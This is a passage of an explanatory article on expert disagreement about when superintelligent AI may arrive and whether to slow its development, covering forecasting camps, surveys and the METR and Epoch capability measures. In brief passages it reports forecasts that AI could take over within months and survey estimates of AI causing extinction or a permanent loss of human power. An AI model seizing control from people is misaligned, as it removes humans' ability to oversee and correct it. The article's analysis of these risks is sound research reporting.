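# How soon superintelligent AI could arrive, and whether its development can be slowed: the disagreement among experts

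## What the two camps claim

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outperform the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Nobody has built it, though several companies say they are trying. Experts disagree about how soon they could succeed and whether governments and companies should slow the work. Some researchers expect superintelligence by about 2040, and many of them expect it within a few years, unless someone deliberately slows its development. Others expect AI to change society over decades, much as electricity and the internet did, at a pace that ordinary institutions can manage.

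The dispute sharpened in November 2026, when METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that development at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the alarm that followed, as people who used to place the worst dangers perhaps a decade away began to talk about the next few years. It also notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that even in the AI safety community most people think the extreme risks are years away, not months.

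### AGI, superintelligence and the steps between

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. There is no agreed threshold for AGI or superintelligence, partly because progress is uneven and a system can reach either level in one subject long before another. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told an NDTV conference that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. He calls current abilities "spiky" because he thinks AI systems are already superintelligent in many ways in mathematics but still fall short on some common sense.

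The term "transformative AI" refers to AI's effects rather than its ability. The usual standard is an impact on society at least as large as the industrial revolution's. AI could meet that standard without beating the best humans at everything, and a very capable system that few people used would not meet it.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027* (a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027), has mostly stopped using the term AGI and now forecasts dates for a series of narrower milestones. The first is the automated coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

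AI research requires more than coding. It also involves deciding which experiments deserve computing time and what the results mean, a skill that the group calls research taste. A superhuman AI researcher has that skill as well. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) again propose a test based on a company's preference. The test is met if the company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Such a system could still be mediocre at law or medicine.

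A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this more exactly. If the system were placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it would have to be able to fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all of them at once.

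The group's highest milestone is superintelligence, which requires the gap between the AI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. A lower milestone, an AI that is superintelligent only at AI research, shows how the group measures this. The AI is ranked by percentile among an imaginary, limitless supply of researchers like those at a leading company, and that percentile is converted into standard deviations above the median. If the company's top researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI has to be another 6 above that researcher, or 9 above the median. Nobody can observe a human population out to 9 standard deviations, so the definition conveys how large the gap is more than it provides a usable test.

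Some critics think the concept of superintelligence makes no sense. In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to superintelligence. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that his argument needs nothing more. Pinker's objection has little force against the automated coder, which anyone can recognise from what a company does with its staff, but it has more against "twice the gap" across all cognitive tasks, which requires putting very different abilities on one scale.

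### How people talk past each other

These distinctions can move a forecast by decades. As the AI Futures Project points out, a 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task, and a median of 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Two people citing this survey could therefore appear to disagree by 69 years.

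Some people predict when AI will have a particular effect, rather than when it will reach a particular capability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, listed examples in November 2026. Different people mean the time until AI has an impact in the physical world, until humans are functionally out of the loop in AI research, until human decisions can no longer change how things turn out, or until everyone is dead.

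A forecaster's most likely year for an event can differ by several years from the median, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, if the forecast gives some probability to much later years. Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that the *AI 2027* team had pushed back its dates. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that the reports had compared an old most likely year with a new median, and had mistaken Eli Lifland's figures for those of his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. The team's forecasts had moved later, but by less than that comparison implied.

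### The two claims, and the condition on one of them

The superintelligence camp forecasts that superintelligence will probably exist by about 2040 if nobody deliberately slows development. Even Kokotajlo, who has some of the shortest timelines of any prominent forecaster, gave a 6% chance in December 2025 that there would still be no AGI in 2050. Forecasts within the camp also differ a good deal. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive during 2027, and they put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and he worries that people have started to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as a possibility.

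The normal-technology camp takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they argue that this "does not require drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so the term doesn't imply a minor impact. They present their view as the median outcome, without probabilities, and they give no date for superintelligence because they consider the concept incoherent as people usually frame it.

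The camp also accepts some regulation. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to a call for a treaty banning the technology, rejects the ban but prioritizes building independent expertise to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. That would be substantial regulation compared with what most software faces.

The two claims contradict each other less directly than the labels suggest, because one is about when a capability will arrive and the other is mostly about what will happen to society and what to do about it.

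The superintelligence camp's forecast depends on a condition that headlines can easily omit. Lifland and colleagues attach the words "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" to their date, and in the same article they call for such a slowdown, through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments imposed a pause in early 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher had appeared by 2029, the forecast would not have failed, because its condition would not have been met. A forecaster's overall probability for a given year should therefore be lower than the conditional one, by an amount that depends on how likely the forecaster thinks a slowdown is.

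A forecaster whose date has passed could use a condition like this as an excuse, because companies delay products all the time and the forecaster could claim that one of those delays counted. The words "substantial" and "deliberate" therefore have to be applied strictly. A shortage of chips, investors who lose patience or a research method that stops producing results would all count against the forecast, because nobody chose them in order to slow AI down. A few weeks' pause at one company should do little to excuse a missed date. Full-speed development up to 2040 without superintelligence would refute the forecast most clearly.

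A slowdown would also leave the other camp's view untested. If governments halted development and no disaster followed, nobody would learn whether ordinary safeguards would have been enough.

### Two questions, four positions

Experts disagree about when superintelligence will arrive and whether it calls for drastic action, which here means deliberately slowing or halting work on the most advanced systems. A person's view on one question does not determine their view on the other.

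| | Slow or halt development | Do not slow development |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence probably by 2040 | Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano | Leopold Aschenbrenner |
| Much later, or not on the present path | Cal Newport, in part | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor |

Kokotajlo co-wrote the call for a pause described above. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, wants a pause until alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) and security are much better. Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

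Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also expects superintelligence soon but draws a different conclusion. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) cites his essay series *Situational Awareness* as a source for what it calls the dominance doctrine. Adherents expect superintelligence within years, think its operators will be able to control it, and believe that whoever builds it first will gain overwhelming military and economic superiority. They therefore believe that a country that slows down alone will lose. In the hopeful version, a coalition of democracies aligned with the United States stays ahead and then presses other countries into a non-proliferation regime. A race for military supremacy is about as drastic as policy gets, though in the opposite direction from a pause, so the doctrine is not a case for leaving things alone. This account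 calls for some caution because it comes from opponents. Amadori, Behrens and their colleagues work at ControlAI and Conjecture, and one of them, Andrea Miotti, wrote the call for a treaty ban that Persuasion's essayist was answering.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic intervention because, they argue, measures designed for a superintelligence that is hard to control would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. In that case, the likely harms would be familiar ones such as inequality.

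Examples for the remaining cell are the hardest to find. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI, and that the attempt is harmful anyway. Those premises give a reason to restrain the companies even if superintelligence never arrives, but they fall short of a demand for a halt. The philosopher Dan Williams is a borderline case. He doubts the fast forecasts but has found no knockdown argument against them, and he thinks the possibility that they are right should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

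### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The article grew out of a workshop that July, where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none.

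The authors list eleven points of agreement. Several depend on the term "strong AGI", which they define as systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything humans can do, faster and cheaper. They agree that until strong AGI exists, AI is a normal technology that takes over some tasks while people move to others, and that firms adopt gradually. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within the decade. They expect AI to reach near-maximum scores on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, within a few years, but none of them would be much surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

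The two camps agree on more policy than their public quarrel suggests. Both hold that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Both oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous, whether or not it led to superintelligence.

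The two camps disagree about what AI progress will lead to. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system can achieve superhuman scores on a software benchmark and still be unable to replace software engineers, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* authors accept that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller, and they expect strong AGI to follow once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would need a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop. For safety, they would rely heavily on means of control other than alignment, but the *AI 2027* authors expect those means to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

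One of the eleven points of agreement from the workshop has not lasted, and the forecasters now disagree about the near term. All five had agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although *AI 2027* authors Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agreed "only barely", with medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. A year later, Lifland and Kokotajlo gave roughly even odds, within a wide range, to something very similar arriving before 2028.

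### Three claims inside one

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits the superintelligence camp's view into three claims. The first is that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, which will speed up progress dramatically (recursive self-improvement). The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive, perhaps by compressing a century of technological progress into a decade. Williams observes that each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale, and he judges that the strongest sceptical arguments count only against the speed and the scale. This description fits Narayanan and Kapoor fairly well, since they too expect that AI could automate most cognitive tasks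 in the long run.

A person can stop agreeing at any of the three stages, or partway through one. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon fully automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. METR's report made him much more confident in the first claim but only moderately more confident in the second. Lifland was similarly unsure about the step from automation to superintelligence in December 2025, when he gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this step altogether, because they think the obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the laboratory, where better design cannot remove them, but they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive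 self-improvement is achieved.

How quickly superintelligence would transform society is also a separate question from when it arrives. Someone could accept that superintelligence will exist by 2035 and still expect hospitals, courts and power grids to take decades to change, because people have to trust a system, pay for it and rebuild their work around it. That person would agree with Kokotajlo on timing and with much of Narayanan's economic outlook, and could consistently support or oppose a pause.

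## What experts say when they are surveyed

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Narayanan publish forecasts because they hold strong views about AI, so their forecasts are a poor guide to what the rest of the field expects. Surveys reach people who have never published a timeline. In one of the main recent surveys, respondents gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all work by 2042. In another, they gave even odds that it would do so at nearly all desk work by about 2050. Both dates are later than many in the superintelligence camp expect, and much earlier than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But another question in the first survey, which appears to mean almost the same thing, produced a date of 2098.

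### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites people who have recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. Of those invited, 738 took part in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The group published the results of its latest round in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses in December 2024 and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of them after excluding replies from people it had invited by mistake.

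The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They also had to judge whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone would use them for it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

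Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and average the curves. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, not the typical respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. In an extreme case, if half the respondents were certain of 2030 and the other half of 2100, the average would reach 50% in 2030 and stay there for seventy years, so a few changed minds could move the published date by decades.

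The table shows the year in which the average reached 50% in each survey, for the question about all tasks and a similar one about all occupations. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio and the others from Grace and colleagues.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

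The date by which experts expect AI to be able to do all tasks barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 18 years earlier over two surveys. The largest shift followed the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

Experts had given dates in the 2040s before, though. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a 2012–13 survey in which experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050. A sample of 296 machine-learning researchers gave 2060 in 2019, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Different people answered each time, so the surveys are weak evidence that anyone changed their mind, but they do count against the idea that expert dates have always moved in one direction.

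None of these dates is for superintelligence, which AI Impacts asks about separately. It asks respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence already exists. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would follow within two years, and a 60% chance within 30. Combined with a date in the 2040s for high-level machine intelligence, those answers make superintelligence by 2040 possible but far from likely. The same respondents gave roughly even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. In the survey's wording, that argument holds that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. These views are hard to reconcile, but perhaps few respondents held all of them, since medians for different questions can come from different people.

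### Every task, or every occupation

In the occupations question, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the date for every occupation should be close to the date for every task. In the first three surveys the two dates were more than 60 years apart, and in the fourth they were still 56 years apart.

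Grace and colleagues say they do not know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks, but the two sets of questions differed in ways that could matter. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and say when that would happen. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". Respondents were also told to assume that science continues without major disruption only in the tasks question, so people answering about occupations could allow for wars, bans and economic crises.

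In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the remaining distance would take a median of 19 more years. This is closer to the 24 years from the direct question about all tasks than to the 93 years from the question about all occupations, so it weakly favours the earlier date. The evidence is weak because people may misjudge how much distance is left, and because human-level performance in one area of AI is a lower bar than doing every task.

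When AI Impacts released its 2022 survey results, Grace (2022) acknowledged in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the headline date was biased because it left out the occupations data, which had produced much later estimates in 2016. News coverage still mostly uses the earlier date.

A much smaller change in wording also changed the answers a lot. AI Impacts gave half its respondents a set of years and asked how likely the milestone was by each one. It gave the other half a set of probabilities and asked for the years. In 2023, answers to the first version implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 34 years, and answers to the second implied the same chance within 17 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Plausibly, many researchers have no settled date in mind, and their answers depend partly on how the question is asked. Trends between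 surveys are therefore more informative than any single date, because AI Impacts kept the wording nearly the same.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

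The panel defines AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do agree, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

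The date of 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including that chance gives a probability of about 20% by 2039 and moves the year of even odds from 2050 to the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they treat the medians as if they all came from one person. On these answers, even AGI by 2040 is unlikely, though the chance is far from negligible.

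The panel was also asked when most experts would agree that the milestone had been reached, which could be years after the technology exists. The milestone is easier than AI Impacts' version in that it excludes physical work and allows AI to cost more than a person, yet the panel's date is later. The delay before experts agree may explain some of the difference.

The panelists also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave on average a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. They therefore gave an impact on the scale of electricity, which Narayanan and Kapoor would still call normal, the same chance as a larger one. The experts' ratings had risen by a fifth of a level on average since the previous summer, and the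 superforecasters' by about twice as much.

### Definitions, conditions and who replies

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and update forecasts, has two well-known questions on AGI that define it differently. As of July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters gave a median date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI". About 1,900 gave a median of October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which has a stricter definition that includes some skill with a robot. Both dates are far earlier than the expert panel's. The definitions explain some of this gap, because passing a fixed set of tests, as Metaculus requires, is easier than beating strong professionals at every desk job. Metaculus users also choose to take part, and people who expect AGI soon may be keener to forecast it.

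Under a looser definition, some experts think AGI has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks outside its training. 22.3% of respondents said this already exists, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% within three to five. Yet 52.4% also thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The survey is small, but more recent than either of the larger ones.

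The conditions attached to a question can affect forecasts as much as the definition does. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the medians as 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. When the superforecasters were asked to assume that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, their figure rose to 18%. The two groups may therefore have disagreed mostly about what AI will be able to do, and less about what would follow.

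Even professional survey designers can misdescribe a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented 23% as the chance that experts gave to a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030. Experts had been asked to predict what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose that scenario as the best match for what had happened. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

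The people who reply may differ from those who don't. Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in December 2024 answered. The group thinks staff at leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues it samples. If such staff expect faster progress than academics do, the survey's dates are later than a representative sample would give. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite worry, that these surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. An opinion article in Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, objected that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This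 makes it less likely that replies depended on characteristics they could observe, such as where people worked, but people's opinions of AI could still have affected whether they replied.

The age of the survey answers is probably a bigger weakness than bias. The answers behind the 2042 date were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic by almost two years. The institute's panel gave its dates half a year before that report.

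### How far experts differ from one another

A median forecast can make a divided group look cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in the institute's early rounds came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. In 2025, for example, the panel's median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Still, the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

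Researchers differ even more about danger. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. As Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of respondents answered 1% or lower and a quarter answered 25% or higher. People often leave out part of the question when they quote the result. In November 2026, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, told TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington state, that the median was around a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". The survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power.

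In the same month, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of such a catastrophe before 2050 and found a similar division. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk between 60% and 80%. Others considered the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and some said that nobody knows enough to give a number.

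In late 2024, AI Impacts' respondents were almost evenly split over the pace of AI development. When asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for a much slower pace had grown from 5% to 9% in a year. In the Cybernews survey, nearly 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the higher figure may not mean that opinion has shifted.

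### The record so far

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2042 or 2050, and no expert has a track record of predicting AGI. Most forecasts of AI test results over a year or two, which can be checked, have been too low.

One of the quickest forecasts to fail concerned METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the institute's spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success. The median forecast for the best result by the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert also expected AI to reach 8 hours at the same success rate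 by 2030, which is less than one and a half doublings from 3.1 hours.

The institute's panel had made a similar mistake before. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems in a very hard programming test during 2026. The institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that AI performance outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. The superforecasters in its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity had also given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that later occurred, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account.

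Researchers in 2016 also appear to have erred in the other direction, expecting machines to master many concrete skills too early. AI Impacts asked that year when machines would be able to do 18 specific tasks, and repeated the questions later. By the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers gave later dates for 15 of the tasks and earlier dates for three. They also expected truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople to be automated later than respondents had in 2016, but AI researchers to be automated earlier. The later dates do not prove that the old ones were wrong, because AI Impacts kept asking about tasks even if its own team thought machines could already do them, and respondents may have read the descriptions strictly.

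Respondents in 2023 gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or write a song that listeners could not tell from a famous artist's work. These forecasts will be hard to score because a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, get AI to do it within a year. There may be no public event that shows whether a forecast was right.

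Each camp can cite this pattern as evidence. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's test scores, which suggests that their dates for AGI could also be too late. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect high scores to arrive long before AI can replace workers, and the jobs whose predicted automation dates moved later after 2016 involve vehicles, surgery and customers. The exception matters most for the short timelines, which depend on automating AI researchers.

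### When the two sides tried to settle it

If the two camps expected different things to happen soon, time would settle much of their argument. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether they did, using an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute's 2022 tournament had already revealed large disagreements about AI between specialists and generalist forecasters.

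The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a study of 22 participants in two groups. The concerned group, made up of specialists, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers ought to change their minds the most. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was and what they would believe about the risk by 2100 if that answer proved correct.

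Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found would be expected to close about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap, or roughly 5%. A small figure makes sense because people's forecasts already allow for the events they expect, so a question can bring two groups closer on average only if they expect different answers to it. These groups mostly had similar expectations for the years up to 2030. The *AI 2027* authors and their critics had the same experience at their 2025 workshop.

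Much of the remaining disagreement came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so the rapid destruction of humanity seemed very unlikely to them. The concerned group started from the history of more intelligent species displacing less intelligent ones, as humans displaced many large mammals. Events before 2030 would do little to settle this disagreement unless they were dramatic.

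The two groups came much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The groups disagreed most strongly about whether serious harm could happen this century.

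## Extrapolating from measured capabilities

Forecasters can extrapolate from how fast AI systems' measured capabilities have improved, rather than survey people's expectations. Forecasts of short timelines rely heavily on two such measurements, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI publishes. Both have risen steadily for years, and simple arithmetic is enough to extend either trend and estimate when AI will reach a given level. Critics mostly accept the arithmetic but doubt that the measurements describe the work AI would have to take over.

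### How METR measures a time horizon

METR paid people with relevant expertise to do software tasks. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, these testers earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR measured a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful testers' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. METR then gave the same tasks to twelve language models released between 2019 and 2025, with no time limit.

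A model usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which is an S-shaped curve that falls smoothly from near 100% success to near 0% as tasks get longer. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the chance of success is:

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The number *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

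The horizon counts human working time, so a model with a horizon of 16 hours may finish a 16-hour task far sooner.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. On a curve through those two points, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

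### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The ECI covers more kinds of ability. It merges 37 benchmarks into one score, according to Benjamin Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Few models have been tested on every benchmark, and some benchmarks are much harder than others, so a plain average would not work. Epoch estimates an ability for each model together with a difficulty and a steepness (how sharply scores rise with ability) for each benchmark, choosing the values that best reproduce the models' actual scores. This lets Epoch compare an old model tested only on easy benchmarks with a new one tested only on hard benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link the two sets.

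The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch sets the scale by giving the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. *General capability and capabilities generally* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Whether a trend looks straight on an ECI chart therefore depends partly on how Epoch built the scale. Hours of human work are easier to interpret, which is one reason forecasters like time horizons.

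### How fast the two measures are rising

The estimated growth rate depends on where the trend starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

The estimated trend also depends on the tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger set of tasks and new testing software, and this alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, even though the models had not changed.

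Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR said the group is serious when it calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

The results from 2026 favour the faster rates. Early in the year the best model had a horizon of about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR calculated that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of December. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, and in March METR tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, whose horizon it estimated at 16 hours or more. Cotra wrote that her forecasts for software engineering from about a month earlier already felt much too conservative.

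In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the ECI had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. These figures imply a doubling about every 4.3 months, close to the four months that METR's chart showed before its latest update. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines a further acceleration in Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

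This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers know which kinds of test matter and train their models to do well on them. Scores on many benchmarks can therefore rise together without an equal rise in general ability. *General capability and capabilities generally* suggests that the acceleration both measures showed in 2024 could result from a flaw they share.

### METR's update of November 2026

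By the spring of 2026 the best models were succeeding at some of METR's hardest tasks. To measure a model's limit, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as ones it completes, and the longest task in the suite took about 30 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, extended the range.

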